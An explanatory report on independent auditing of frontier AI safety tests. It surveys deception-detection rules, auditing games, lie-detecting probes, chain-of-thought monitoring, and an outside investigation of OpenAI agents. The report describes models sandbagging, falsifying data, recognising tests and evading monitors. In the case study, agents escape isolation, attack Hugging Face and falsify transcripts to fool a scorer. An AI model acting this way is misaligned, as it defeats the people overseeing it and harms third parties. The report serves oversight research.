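# Independent Auditing of AI Safety Testing: Who Should Audit, and How Rules on Detecting Deception Could Be Enforced

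## What a safety audit is, and what a rule on detecting deception would require

An AI safety audit is a check by an outside party of an AI developer's claims, systems and practices against a stated standard, using information that the public cannot see. Most of the debate concerns frontier developers, the few companies that train the most capable AI models. These companies largely test their own models, decide which results to publish, and negotiate outsiders' access case by case. In tests, some of the models deceive by misreporting their work, falsifying data or, when testers instruct them to, evading the software that monitors them. A law could require companies to look for such behaviour, but it would achieve little unless outsiders could tell whether the companies had looked properly. That is hard because both a company and its model can mislead an auditor.

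### Audits, evaluations and verification

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes between verification, evaluation and auditing. Verification means confirming whether a specific claim is true, such as a company's figure for the computing power it used in training. Evaluation means measuring or characterising some property of a model or of the organisation that runs it. In an audit, which is broader than either, a qualified party systematically examines a company's records, technology and claims to assure others that the stated information is accurate or that the company meets a standard. An audit may include evaluations or review the ones the developer ran, but an evaluation alone is not an audit. For example, a model can do well on a deception test at a company that has no procedure for acting on a bad result, and the test alone would not reveal that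 the procedure is missing.

Checks also differ in who performs them. In an internal check, the developer's staff test their own model. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document released with that model, describes a simple example in which staff gave the model a task that would normally need a web search, made the search tool unavailable, and counted how often the final answer failed to mention the problem. In a contracted check, the developer brings in an outside group to run particular tests. Apollo Research, which tests models for strategic deception, had three days with a near-final version of Astra and tested it in six simulated environments. In a third-party audit, outsiders go further and judge the developer's own account of its safety. Brundage and colleagues count a review by METR, an independent evaluator, among the earliest examples. METR reviewed a report in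 which the developer Anthropic had assessed the risk of sabotage by its models. Brundage and colleagues place that review at the lowest of their four AI Assurance Levels, which grade how much confidence an audit's conclusions deserve.

The distinction between contracted and third-party work is blurry. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) uses "third-party assessment" for all outside checks, and Apollo's staff are as much outsiders as METR's. The terms on which evaluators work matter more than what the work is called. At the end of 2025, Brundage and colleagues found that participation was voluntary, that evaluations typically ran under confidential one-off contracts, and that evaluators depended on the companies' goodwill for access and sometimes for money.

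### How a developer tests a model before release

The Astra card describes one developer's procedure. OpenAI required Astra to pass a set of alignment evaluations, which test whether a model keeps to what its developer intends, before making it broadly available to its own staff. Many of the company's tests are staged situations, run without the product's protective layers so that the model's own tendencies show. One used a honeypot, a forbidden target left within reach. Testers gave the model hacking exercises that were extremely hard or impossible, and put a second copy of the prize in surrounding infrastructure that the model had no permission to attack. The previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, mounted a substantial attack on that infrastructure in 55.4% of attempts at its highest reasoning setting, while Astra never did.

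A model may recognise a staged situation as a test, so OpenAI also took 54,218 past internal coding tasks, had each model redo the final turn, and used an automated monitor to grade what it did. The monitor flagged Astra for serious misbehaviour 34 times, compared with 73 times for its predecessor.

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, also tested Astra, using simulated hacking exercises in which somebody seemed to have left internet access on by accident. Astra took malicious actions against targets outside the exercise in 60 of 499 runs (12%) when the instructions did not mention the internet, and in 2 of 500 when they ruled it out. It never went out of bounds in the honeypot test, which offered a broadly similar temptation, so one score from one test is weak evidence about a model's character. Part of the difference may be that Astra often reasoned that the institute's internet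 might be fake, though the institute does not yet know how far that reasoning affected what the model did.

Developers publish such results in a system card, usually on the day of release. They write the card themselves, including the summaries of what outsiders found, and can revise it. Six days after Astra's release, OpenAI reworked the section on models that reason about how they will be graded and removed a comparison chart that it considered confusing. Later that month it corrected health scores that a misconfigured test had distorted. The company logged both changes openly, and nothing suggests bad faith. But readers of the card cannot inspect the runs behind the numbers, before or after a correction.

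### Scheming, sandbagging and evaluation awareness

Scheming is a model's covert pursuit of aims that its developer or user did not give it. *Training Natural Schemers* (2026), an experimental study of how scheming might arise, explains why it undermines testing. A scheming model behaves as its developers intend when it believes they are training or evaluating it, and pursues its own goals when it believes they are not, so a model that schemes more skilfully looks safer in tests.

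Sandbagging is deliberate underperformance on a test. A model might, for example, give wrong answers to questions about dangerous chemistry because a high score would delay its release. Since intent is hard to establish, researchers often study something simpler. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) counted a model as a stand-in for a sandbagger if it was trained to do worse unless a trigger such as a password appeared, and if the password raised its score by at least ten percentage points on at least one task. Legislators face the same choice of definition. To enforce a rule against intentional underperformance, an auditor would have to establish a motive, whereas a rule against conditional underperformance could be enforced by finding the trigger and comparing the model's scores with and without it.

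Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to tell that it is being tested. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) measure this ability but not the propensity to act on it. They collected 746 transcripts, 413 from evaluations and 333 from real use, and asked 12 models up to five closed questions about where each transcript came from. A transcript's score is the share of a model's answers that point to an evaluation. The model's overall result is, in effect, the probability that it scores a randomly chosen evaluation transcript higher than a randomly chosen real one, so 0.5 amounts to guessing and 1 to perfect discrimination. The 12 models ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, and the newest models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each did better than the same company's older ones. Using one fixed set of questions for every model understated awareness by up to 0.08.

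A model's chain of thought, the written reasoning it produces before it answers or acts, sometimes shows that it is aware of being tested. Apollo found that Astra's reasoning expressed awareness of a test in 41.1% of samples at one reasoning setting and 50.6% at the highest. Given those rates and the short testing window, Apollo concluded that the little misbehaviour it had seen was not substantial evidence about Astra's alignment in either direction. A chain of thought that never mentions testing is little reassurance. Anthropic reported that its model Claude Mythos 5 showed significant evaluation awareness and did not always put it into words. OpenAI found that Astra, when prompted to, could sandbag in ways that evaded monitors built to catch sandbagging.

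An auditor's access determines what they can examine. With black-box access, an auditor can only send inputs and read outputs. White-box access also includes the numerical activity inside the model as it processes text. Access to the chain of thought falls somewhere between the two. Li and colleagues describe experiments in which researchers with white-box access detected evaluation awareness directly from the model's internal activity, and others in which altering the relevant signals changed the model's safety-related behaviour. Most outside evaluators had only black-box access when Brundage and colleagues surveyed the field.

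### Two possible deceivers

A report that a model behaved well in testing can mislead an auditor in two ways. The model may have behaved well because it detected the test, in which case the company may be honest and misled too. Or the company may have run several tests and reported only the favorable ones, tested a different version from the one it sold, or softened a negative finding.

The methods for detecting a deceptive model and a deceptive company have little in common. To detect deception by a model, an auditor needs better experiments, with more realistic scenarios, access to the model's internals, and comparisons of its behaviour when it appears to be under observation and when it does not. Detecting deception by a company requires roughly what a financial auditor needs: complete logs, records of decisions, interviews with staff and the freedom to rerun tests. Even excellent researchers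 could miss a withheld result if they analyse only the files the company provides. An accountant with every file might correctly certify that the records are complete, but fail to detect that the model behaved differently because it was being tested.

Companies have a motive to make their test results look better than they are, since safety teams can come under pressure to narrow their tests or sign off early to meet a launch date. Only the highest of the assurance levels proposed by Brundage and colleagues would rule out materially significant deception by the company, and they judge that level not yet feasible. Financial auditing has a related problem, in that the public tends to believe a clean audit guarantees the absence of fraud, while auditors promise less than that.

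### Three forms of rule

Suppose a company called Harrow is about to release a model called Tern. Harrow's staff have run Tern through 1,000 simulated research tasks in which honest data would be an obstacle to finishing. Tern falsified the data in four of them. Its chain of thought mentioned that it might be in a test in half of the 1,000 runs, but in none of the four where it falsified data.

The mildest deception-detection rule would require Harrow to test Tern for deception before release. An auditor would have to verify that the tests took place, that staff ran them on the version of Tern that Harrow means to release, and that the tests could have caught deception. Whether they could have depends heavily on the number of runs. If a model falsifies data with probability *p* in each independent run, the chance that *n* runs show nothing is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Apollo caught Astra falsifying data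 in 17 of 10,000 runs, a rate of 0.17%. At that rate, a test of 100 runs would have had an 84% chance of catching nothing.

Evaluation awareness adds a further problem, which more runs do not reduce. Suppose that Tern recognises a share *r* of tests, falsifies data only when it does not recognise a test, and never mistakes ordinary use for a test. The rate that Harrow observes is then (1 − *r*) times the rate in ordinary use. Four falsifications in 1,000 runs would mean a rate in ordinary use of 0.8% if Tern recognised half of the tests, and 8% if it recognised 95% of them. The chain of thought does not settle which rate is right, because a model can recognise a test without mentioning it. A statute that required only "a test for deception" would leave the number of runs and the design of the test to Harrow, which could comply with fifty runs of a quiz that is obviously a test.

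Under a duty to report, Harrow would have to disclose what it found, to the public or to a government office. The auditor's main concern here is completeness. Harrow could truthfully report "four in 1,000" even if it ran five versions of the test and shelved one, as badly designed, after Tern falsified the data 60 times. To verify the report, an auditor needs a list of every run, recorded at the time by a system that staff cannot edit, and access to the discarded runs. If the duty also covers events in real use, the auditor must establish when Harrow knew about them, by comparing the date of the report with the dates on which monitoring software raised a flag and somebody read it. A reporting duty is also weak on its own because a company that never looks for deception has nothing to report.

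The strictest rule would forbid Harrow from releasing Tern, or even using it inside the company, if measured deception exceeded a threshold. If the threshold were 0.5%, Tern would pass on its observed rate of 0.4%, or four events in 1,000 runs. It would fail on the upper end of the 95% confidence interval, which runs from about 0.1% to 1.0%. It would also fail on the rate of 0.8% found by counting only the runs in which Tern did not mention a test. The law would have to specify which figure counts.

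Harrow would also have an incentive to choose a test that Tern passes, or to train Tern on the test's own scenarios, which could lower the score without making the model more honest. An auditor would therefore need to see what went into training. (OpenAI identifies several evaluations that it built only after Astra's training had ended, which partly addresses this concern.) If the prohibition extends to internal use, the auditor would also need to know what Harrow's engineers are running on the company's own computers, because the public product does not show this. The grades that companies now assign to their own models would make poor thresholds. Anthropic recently raised its estimate of catastrophic risk from misaligned behaviour from "very low" to "low", citing greater uncertainty after incidents in cybersecurity evaluations. That may be a candid judgement, but "low" does not specify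 a result that an auditor could check.

### What the law requires now

No law in force appears to prescribe a specific test for deception. The nearest provisions in the United States are in the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), which covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and places its heavier duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. These large developers must publish and follow a safety framework that describes how they assess and manage catastrophic risks, including the risk that a model used inside the company circumvents oversight. They can choose how to assess these risks. When they release a model, they must also summarise their risk assessments, the results and the extent of outside evaluators' involvement, which they can do in a system card. Frontier developers must report, as a critical safety incident, a model's use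 of deceptive techniques to subvert their controls or monitoring if it materially increases catastrophic risk and happens outside a test designed to elicit it. The law also bans the companies themselves from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, with an exception for reasonable statements made in good faith.

These provisions do fairly little in Tern's case. The four falsifications happened in a test designed to elicit them, so they are not an incident. Harrow would have to summarise the test only if it formed part of a catastrophic-risk assessment under its framework, and no statutory threshold prevents release. But if Harrow had written a 0.5% limit into its own framework, its duty to comply with the framework would hold it to that limit until it published an amendment and a justification.

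New York's amended RAISE Act and a new Illinois statute follow the same template, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). Another law firm, Cooley, does not include a deception test in its list of the obligations that California and New York share. Brundage and colleagues find that the European Union's code of practice covers unintended model behaviour, which they take to include misalignment, more fully than the California and New York laws do, although covering a category of risk is not the same as prescribing a test for it.

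Illinois adds an annual independent audit, which neither California nor New York requires. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* takes effect on 1 January 2027 and the audits begin a year later, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). Under the act, the auditor must report whether the developer has "substantially complied" with duties that centre on a framework the developer wrote for itself, so if Harrow's framework contains no deception test, its Illinois auditor will have none to check.

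## Can auditors find deception that was planted on purpose?

If a developer's framework includes a deception test, an auditor still has to ask whether the test would detect a deceptive model. Testing an ordinary model cannot answer this, because nobody knows whether that model is deceptive. Researchers therefore plant the deception themselves in exercises called auditing games. One group, the red team, trains a model to have a hidden aim or to underperform on tests, and another, the blue team, investigates the model without knowing what the red team did. The blue team's success rate ranges from zero to 100%, depending mainly on what it may examine, how well the model conceals its behaviour, and whether the team already knows what to look for.

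### Hidden aims and the value of training data

Marks, Treutlein and colleagues introduced the blind format at Anthropic in 2025. They gave a model the hidden objective of exploiting flaws in how its answers were scored, then trained it to conceal that objective. Three of the four blue teams found it, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026), a later benchmark of auditing tools. *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (Lamerton and Roger, 2026) reports that direct questioning in the 2025 study had a 0% success rate under realistic conditions.

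AI auditors have since tried the same game, with less success. In *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (2025), an AI agent that could chat with the model, analyse data and use tools for reading the model's internal activity solved it 13% of the time. The agent tended to fixate on its first ideas. When the researchers ran many agents in parallel and pooled their findings, the rate rose to 42%.

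Much of the success in these games depended on access to the training data. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) explains that earlier tools for reading a model's internals worked by helping auditors trace odd behaviour back to the data that caused it. Anthropic tested whether auditors could succeed without that data, using a model with a single hidden motive behind dozens of strange habits, such as putting chocolate in every recipe. In the new method, one copy of the model describes the internal activity in words and another tries to reconstruct the activity from that description alone. Training rewards descriptions that allow a close reconstruction. Auditors who had these descriptions found the motive 12% to 15% of the time, compared with less than 3% for auditors with other interpretability tools. The descriptions sometimes include invented details, so Anthropic looks for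 recurring themes and tries to confirm them by other means.

Lamerton and Roger's own experiment is stronger evidence that auditors should have access to training data. They trained three small open models to favour one politician by encouraging users towards extreme acts in that politician's interest, but only under narrow conditions. When the conditions held, the models did this about 70% of the time. Auditors with black-box access tried five fixed techniques and detected nothing, even after learning which conditions set the behaviour off. Once they knew which politician to ask about, the detection rate rose to at most 17% and was still zero for many combinations of model and technique. An AI monitor that rated samples of the training data did identify the planted conversations, although its precision fell as the experimenters diluted them to about 3% of the data. If a company withholds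 its training data, auditors therefore lack the evidence most likely to expose a hidden aim this narrow.

Knowing what to look for can matter as much as access. In *Differential Auditing for Undesired Behavior*, the blue team had to identify which of two nearly identical neural networks was compromised. One family of methods was right every time, but it used hints from the red team.

In one study, the best tool for finding planted behaviours did not need white-box access, meaning a view of the model's internals. Sheshadri and colleagues planted 14 behaviours, including flattery and a preference for Russia's geopolitical interests, in 56 models. An AI agent audited every model 16 times with each set of tools. It could make ten guesses per audit and succeeded if at least one was right. It succeeded in 35.5% of audits with ordinary chat and 58% with the best tool, which used a second AI model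 to write many varied openings that the target then continued as plain text. This tool requires a way to prompt the model outside the usual chat format, which an auditor using only the public chat product would lack.

Tools that read or altered a model's internal activity raised the average success rate on the easier models from 40.2% to 46.9%. On models with stronger training against confession, the auditing agent did slightly worse with these tools than with plain chat. It often ignored useful tools or followed false leads that the tools produced. The agent ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, so a more capable auditor might do better with the same access. Every model in the benchmark had something to find, so the benchmark does not measure how often an auditor would wrongly flag a model with nothing to find.

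### Honest models and false alarms

The UK AI Security Institute's sandbagging game did measure false accusations. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* reports that the red team prepared five models, two that underperformed on purpose and three that were honest. Two of the honest models had harmless but suspicious habits, such as switching languages while reasoning. The blue team, three or four people with full copies of the models, had 160 person-hours to read transcripts, try different prompts and examine internal activity. They classified one of the five models correctly. They put the probability of sandbagging above 90% for each honest model, and judged only one model fit for release, which was a sandbagger.

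The blue team then received another 80 person-hours and permission to train the models. Training on a single correct answer from a test brought out a sandbagger's full performance on that test, which exposed the model the team had cleared. But the team ran out of time to try the method everywhere, and they lost confidence in their one correct verdict from the first phase. They finished with two correct verdicts out of five, while tossing a coin for each model would average two and a half. The honest models also sometimes improved after the same training, so improvement alone does not prove sandbagging. The method is better at removing underperformance than at detecting it, and the institute's researchers recommend that developers use it for removal.

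Anthropic got a much better result on an easier problem. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) trained three versions of a Claude model to sabotage the company's work, without training them to hide it, and added two benign versions. An automated agent generated about 2,100 test transcripts. A researcher who does the same job in the company's real pre-release audits then had two hours to judge the models, and he identified all five correctly. Random guessing would do that one time in 32.

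The automated agent's report and scores pointed to only one of the three saboteurs. The agent had individually flagged almost all the incriminating transcripts from the other two, but these did not stand out in averages over thousands of transcripts, many of which showed milder misbehaviour. The researcher found them by reading the highest-scoring transcripts himself. An outside auditor who received only the report and scores would probably have missed these two saboteurs, even though neither was trying to hide.

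An auditor may also have to check the developer's safety research, which AI systems increasingly help to carry out. Shenoy, Zang and colleagues (2026), in *Auditors Struggle to Catch Sabotage In End-to-End Transcripts of AI Safety Research*, tested how well auditors can do this at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. A human researcher, standing in for a future model, ran ten safety experiments honestly and then produced 12 sabotaged versions that aimed to reverse or distort the main conclusion. Twenty-five auditors carried out 104 audits of 90 minutes each. They had the code, the results, logs of the researcher's commands, AI assistants, and unlimited computing power for rerunning experiments. Most outside evaluators get less access than this from a developer.

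The auditors did little better than chance. Shenoy and colleagues measured performance by AUROC, the probability that auditors report more suspicion of a sabotaged piece of work than of an honest one (0.5 amounts to guessing). The auditors scored 0.59, with a 95% interval from 0.37 to 0.77. If they had raised an alarm whenever they thought sabotage at least 54% likely, they would have caught 51% of the sabotaged cases and wrongly accused 31% of the honest ones. A threshold of 30% would have caught 82% of the sabotaged cases but wrongly accused 73% of the honest ones. Auditors fully diagnosed a planted flaw in only 17% of their opportunities to do so. For 16 of the 33 flaws, no auditor found even part of the problem.

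The saboteur's one unrealistic advantage was knowing the honest result before starting. One person did all the sabotage, so the rates might differ with another saboteur. Still, the auditors' difficulty had little to do with access. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, which couldn't run experiments, scored 0.74 and 0.73, though with so few cases their lead over humans is uncertain. Taking the better of two human audits for each flaw raised the average identification score, which gives half credit for a partial diagnosis, from 21.9% to 33.9%.

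### Lie detectors that read a model's internal activity

An auditor with white-box access can also use a probe, a simple classifier that estimates from a model's internal activity whether the model is being deceptive. In one design from *Did you lie?* (2026), the model is asked after each answer whether it has just lied, and the probe reads the activity at the point where the model replies yes or no. The researchers set the alarm threshold so that the probe flags 1% of ordinary answers, but the false-alarm rate may differ in the situations an auditor cares about.

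The most favourable recent evidence is in *Telling FIBS* (2026), which compares probes with other monitors at a false-positive rate of 1%. For each AI agent in the comparison, the best probe flagged more of the steps after misbehaviour began than either a separate AI model reading the transcript or the agent's own report. On one large Qwen model, its lead over the separate AI model was 25 to 28 percentage points. Probes did far worse on the smallest models.

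A detector with a high AUROC can still perform poorly for an auditor, who can tolerate only a few false alarms. In *AgentDecept* (2026), a probe for falsification reached an AUROC of 0.979 on transcripts from Google's Gemini. It caught 56.8% of the deceptive transcripts when the threshold was set to flag 2% of neutral turns, and 18.9% when it was set to flag 1%. The probe read the activity of a different model, GLM-4.7-Flash, as that model processed the Gemini transcripts, so an auditor might be able to use such a probe without access to Gemini's internals. The UK institute's blue team also had trouble with false alarms. Its probes correctly indicated deception in one sandbagger, but they also reacted to an honest model's use of double negatives, and the team did not trust them enough to rely on them.

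When deception is rare, even a far better detector would raise mostly false alarms. Suppose it catches 95% of deceptive sessions and wrongly flags 1% of honest ones, and an auditor applies it to a million sessions, of which 1,000 are deceptive. It will flag 950 deceptive sessions and 9,990 honest ones. Fewer than one alarm in eleven is real, and reading them all at ten minutes each would take the auditor more than 1,800 hours. For even half the alarms to be real, the false-positive rate would have to fall below 0.1%. If the detector caught only 18.9% of deceptive sessions, as the *AgentDecept* probe did at its stricter setting, there would be 189 real alarms and 9,990 false ones. Shenoy and colleagues give a similar figure for their human auditors. If 1% of research projects were sabotaged, auditors who reported that sabotage was more likely than not would be right only about 1.6% of the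 time.

An auditor could detect deception by counting alarms instead of reading the flagged transcripts, but only if they knew the false-positive rate almost exactly. At a rate of 1%, a million honest sessions should produce about 10,000 alarms, so the 10,940 in the example are too many to be luck. But if the rate were really 1.1%, honest sessions alone would produce about 11,000. Probes are therefore more useful for choosing which transcripts a person should read than for certifying that a model is honest.

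### Reading the chain of thought

The chain of thought is easier to inspect than internal activity, and monitors that read it can catch what a model's actions do not reveal. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Davies and Bearman, 2026) lists five conditions for this to work. The model must need written reasoning for complex tasks, the reasoning must be in readable language, and it must reflect the computation that produced the answer. The monitor must catch harmful behaviour in the text, and must do better with the text than with actions alone. Davies and Bearman found that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind each publish some but not all of the relevant measurements. Outsiders cannot reproduce the published scores without the raw reasoning. Apollo, for example, had no access to GPT-5.6 Sol's chain of thought, so it had to compare Astra's awareness of testing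 with that of an older model.

The conditions are becoming harder to meet. OpenAI reports that Astra can do much more than earlier models without any written reasoning, and that its chains of thought are shorter and sometimes nearly empty. Astra is also better at controlling what it writes there. When testers gave it arbitrary instructions about its reasoning, such as avoiding certain words, it complied in 60.9% of chains of moderate length. GPT-5.6 Sol managed this in 16.1% of such chains, and the older GPT-5.5 in only 1.7%. OpenAI has found no sign that Astra can hide the reasoning a task requires inside unrelated text, which limits what it could conceal. According to Davies and Bearman, Google DeepMind has also described Gemini 4 Argon as harder to monitor than its predecessors.

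OpenAI also instructed Astra to carry out sabotage during coding work and hide it from monitors. Astra was much better than its predecessor at evading monitors that saw only the chain of thought. A sensitive monitor that saw the full record, including the actions, missed almost nothing. (OpenAI's production system, which must also decide how urgent each alarm is, sometimes failed to give the sabotage top priority.) So an auditor looking for sabotage that leaves visible traces should ask for the full record. Sandbagging is harder to detect because deliberate and honest failures can involve the same actions, and may differ only in the chain of thought. That makes Astra's ability to sandbag undetected on instruction especially worrying.

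### What a clean result is worth when the model may recognise the test

If an auditor runs 300 independent tests and sees no deception, the auditor can say with 95% confidence that the model deceives in less than about 1% of runs. A model that deceived in 1% of runs would show no deception in 300 tests only about 5% of the time. The upper limit is roughly three divided by the number of runs, so showing with the same confidence that the rate is below 1 in 1,000 takes about 3,000 runs with no deception. At the rate at which Astra falsified data in Apollo's test, an evaluator would need about 1,760 runs for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once.

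These bounds apply only to the situations the auditor tested, and only if the model behaves the same way outside the test. For a model like Tern, which deceives only in tests it fails to recognise, the bound from 300 clean runs would rise to 2% if it recognised half of the tests and to 20% if it recognised 95%, and there would be no bound if it recognised all of them.

Anthropic has used its method for putting internal activity into words to measure how often Claude recognizes a test without saying so. In a test of whether Claude would take destructive actions while coding, the descriptions showed signs of evaluation awareness 16% of the time, although Claude never voiced any suspicion. The figure was 26% on a popular coding benchmark and below 1% in real conversations. Anthropic also reports that Claude Sonnet 5 voices such awareness significantly more often than its earlier models. OpenAI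 designed its replays of real coding tasks to be realistic, but Astra's reasoning still showed awareness of evaluation in 9.6% of them, compared with 0.76% of the original sessions. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) describes a case in which an outside evaluator declined to give any assessment of a model's alignment because the model so often said that it was being tested.

But recognising a test does not necessarily change what a model does. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites Knecht and colleagues, who found that reasoning models behave much the same whether or not they say they are being tested, and Nayan and colleagues, who treat recognising a test and acting on that recognition as separate abilities. OpenAI's data also suggest this. When the company excluded every replayed task in which either model mentioned evaluation,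 Astra still received about 57% fewer serious flags than its predecessor. But this filter misses any awareness that the models did not put into words. A better check would be to change a model's awareness and see whether its behaviour changes. Hua and colleagues trained a model to behave differently in tests, then adjusted its internal activity so that it behaved in a test as it did with real users. An auditor would need white-box access to do the same, and would still have to show that the adjustment works on a model whose awareness nobody planted.

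### From planted deception to the natural kind

All the error rates above come from deception that somebody created or from cases that somebody could label. A model that becomes deceptive by itself might look quite different. The most direct evidence for this comes from *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (2026), in which a lie detector achieved overall scores of 0.94 and 0.98 on two Llama models. The detector almost perfectly identified the lies that the models were instructed to tell, but it could barely distinguish their spontaneous lies from the truth. The high overall scores came from the instructed lies, which are less of a concern to an auditor.

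The success rate in an auditing game could overestimate or underestimate how often auditors would catch natural deception, and nobody yet knows which. Sheshadri and colleagues suggest that planted behaviours may be unusually easy to find, because narrow training changes a small and recognisable part of the model. The UK institute's researchers point out that their sandbaggers may have been unusually hard to catch, because they learned to underperform directly and had no need to reason about it in the chain of thought, where a naturally scheming model might reveal its deception.

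Defenders of the games can reply that there is no other way to count an auditor's misses. Researchers have examples of deception that nobody planted, including Astra's falsified data in Apollo's test and the falsified records in the incident at OpenAI in July 2026. Such cases can show that a method detects something real, but not what share of deception it misses, because nobody knows how many other cases went unnoticed. Researchers can also plant the same behaviour in several ways and see whether the results hold up, as Sheshadri and colleagues did. Their agent's average success rate varied widely for the same set of behaviours, from 22.2% on the kind of model that was hardest to audit to 51.3% on the easiest. The rate for natural deception could fall outside that range.

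The reply is more convincing for some uses of the games than for others. If a company deliberately trained a model to fool its evaluators, the deception would be planted, and the sandbagging game simulates that fairly directly. The games can also disqualify a method, because a technique that misses a hidden aim known to be present cannot support a general claim that a model has none. But the games do not justify applying their detection rates to a model that became deceptive in ordinary training. An auditor who quotes such a rate should say how the test models acquired their deception.

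### What an auditor could certify today

An auditor with complete logs and a clear definition of deception can certify that a model deceived in a particular run, without needing a detector with a known error rate. Others can check the transcript and repeat the test, and one confirmed case refutes a claim that the model never deceives.

If the audit finds no deception, the auditor can certify only that a named version of the model showed none in 3,000 independent runs of a stated test, and that its rate of deception under those conditions is therefore below about 0.1% with 95% confidence. The certificate should also report how often the model appeared to recognise the test, and whether the auditor measured this from the chain of thought, internal activity or both. It should not present the 0.1% bound as a rate for ordinary use.

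If an auditor is allowed to train a model suspected of sandbagging, and its score rises sharply after one or a few demonstrations, the auditor can certify that the original score understated what the model can do. A regulator worried about dangerous capabilities needs to know the higher score, whatever the reason for the lower one. But the auditor could not say that the model had underperformed on purpose, because honest models sometimes improve too.

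Anthropic's exercise suggests that an experienced person with the full transcripts can detect a model that sabotages openly, but five models and one auditor from inside the company are weak evidence for a formal assurance. No current method would justify certifying that a model has no hidden aim, that it is not sandbagging, or that a body of safety research is free of skilled sabotage. An auditor of Harrow's model Tern could confirm the four falsifications in 1,000 runs and the version on which they occurred, but would have to refuse to certify that Tern falsifies data in only 0.4% of its real work.

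## Outside researchers investigate OpenAI

In August 2026, three outside researchers reported on deception that nobody had planted, after investigating inside OpenAI on terms they had negotiated with the company. OpenAI let them in voluntarily, so the case is a test of what outsiders can find out when the company being investigated decides how long they stay and what they see.

In July 2026, OpenAI launched tens of thousands of AI agents on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which a model must break into a program through one specified flaw. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that an estimated 30% to 40% of the programs cannot be attacked that way, and that agents with impossible tasks looked for ways to cheat. About 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another found a way to communicate and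 exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them then attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Hugging Face locked them out on 13 July. The agents already knew how to generate the answers to their tasks, but they wrongly believed that the benchmark's scorer would read their transcripts and disqualify them, and they hoped to find clues at Hugging Face about how to fool it. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that OpenAI took at least a week from the first problematic behaviour to discover that its own models were responsible, and that Hugging Face had contacted the FBI by then. California has since sued OpenAI over the incident.

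### The terms

Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work at the evaluator METR. Ryan Greenblatt is chief scientist at Redwood Research and worked on the investigation under contract to METR. On 29 July they agreed with OpenAI on seven questions to investigate: which models took part, what instructions the agents had, what they did and in what order, how they reasoned, whether they concealed their actions, whether they collaborated, and whether the benchmark contributed to the misbehaviour. OpenAI asked for the last question and set the period under investigation, 26 June to 13 July.

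METR had just published its own proposal for such investigations, but the agreement left out three of its questions: whether the incident belonged to a broader pattern, whether the agents would have done worse things in other circumstances, and how training had produced the behaviour. The agreement also excluded OpenAI's safeguards, its own investigation and its planned fixes. The period it covered left out two matters that OpenAI had disclosed: agents had used unsanctioned message boards during training since May, and they continued to compromise OpenAI's infrastructure after 13 July. The public still depends on OpenAI's account of all these subjects.

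The investigators spent six days on OpenAI's premises. They examined the main message board and about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' raw chains of thought, and they spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers. They could not search OpenAI's systems themselves and had to request each dataset. They also could not run the internal research model behind about 95% of the agents in the attack. OpenAI had deactivated the model, encrypted it and closed it to its own researchers.

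This last restriction limited what they could conclude, because a transcript records only what an agent did once. METR's proposal, as The Decoder summarises it, called for investigators to run every model involved, reproduce the behaviour in similar situations and search the training data for earlier cases. Wijk and colleagues plausibly concluded from the transcripts that impossible tasks drove agents to look for ways to cheat. Nobody outside OpenAI could test this directly by giving the same model solvable tasks and seeing whether it still cheated.

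METR took no fee, but it accepted about $400,000 worth of free use of OpenAI's models. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the published report, apart from a general description of the scope and terms. It allowed the published report to include 30 verbatim extracts from the agents' reasoning, compared with more than 100 in the investigators' private report, and removed some context about how it had trained and used the main model. It also commented on the draft's structure, emphasis and tone, and the investigators made changes in response. They state that OpenAI removed nothing else important to their conclusions, except where noted in the text.

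### What a two-day investigation would have missed

The original plan was a single two-day visit. OpenAI first supplied about 80 transcripts, then about 200 more, which it had found by searching for signs of the intrusion. The full contents of the message board arrived late on the final day. The investigators wrote a draft saying that they could not reach confident conclusions, and on 3 August they proposed a broader dataset. They offered to publish without the broader data if they could describe the gap. OpenAI accepted, explaining that the full data would take a long time to assemble, and invited them back to work on what they had.

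During the second visit, the investigators checked how complete the transcripts were. They drew 100 random messages from the board and tried to trace each to the agent that wrote it. Fifteen of the messages concerned the attack on Hugging Face, and the investigators could trace only three of them. OpenAI repeated the exercise with about 300 messages and estimated that the transcripts contained roughly 30% of the relevant activity. It then collected 1,196 transcripts with a simple search for any agent that had used the main board, and invited the investigators back a third time. This time they linked 99 of 100 random messages to an agent whose transcript they had, though they inferred a few of the links. With one miss in 100, they could be 95% confident that the collection covered the agents that wrote at least about 95% of the messages.

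On the third visit, the investigators also learned that agents had falsified parts of the transcripts. They found clear evidence of this in at least 96 transcripts, about 7% of those they examined. Every case they found was a small, obvious experiment, and where the agents gave a reason, it was to deceive the automated scorer rather than people. But the search missed some known cases, so the true share is probably higher, and the investigators could not rule out subtler falsification. An earlier search for deception had found none of this. If OpenAI had not invited the investigators back a third time, their report would probably have treated the transcripts as accurate.

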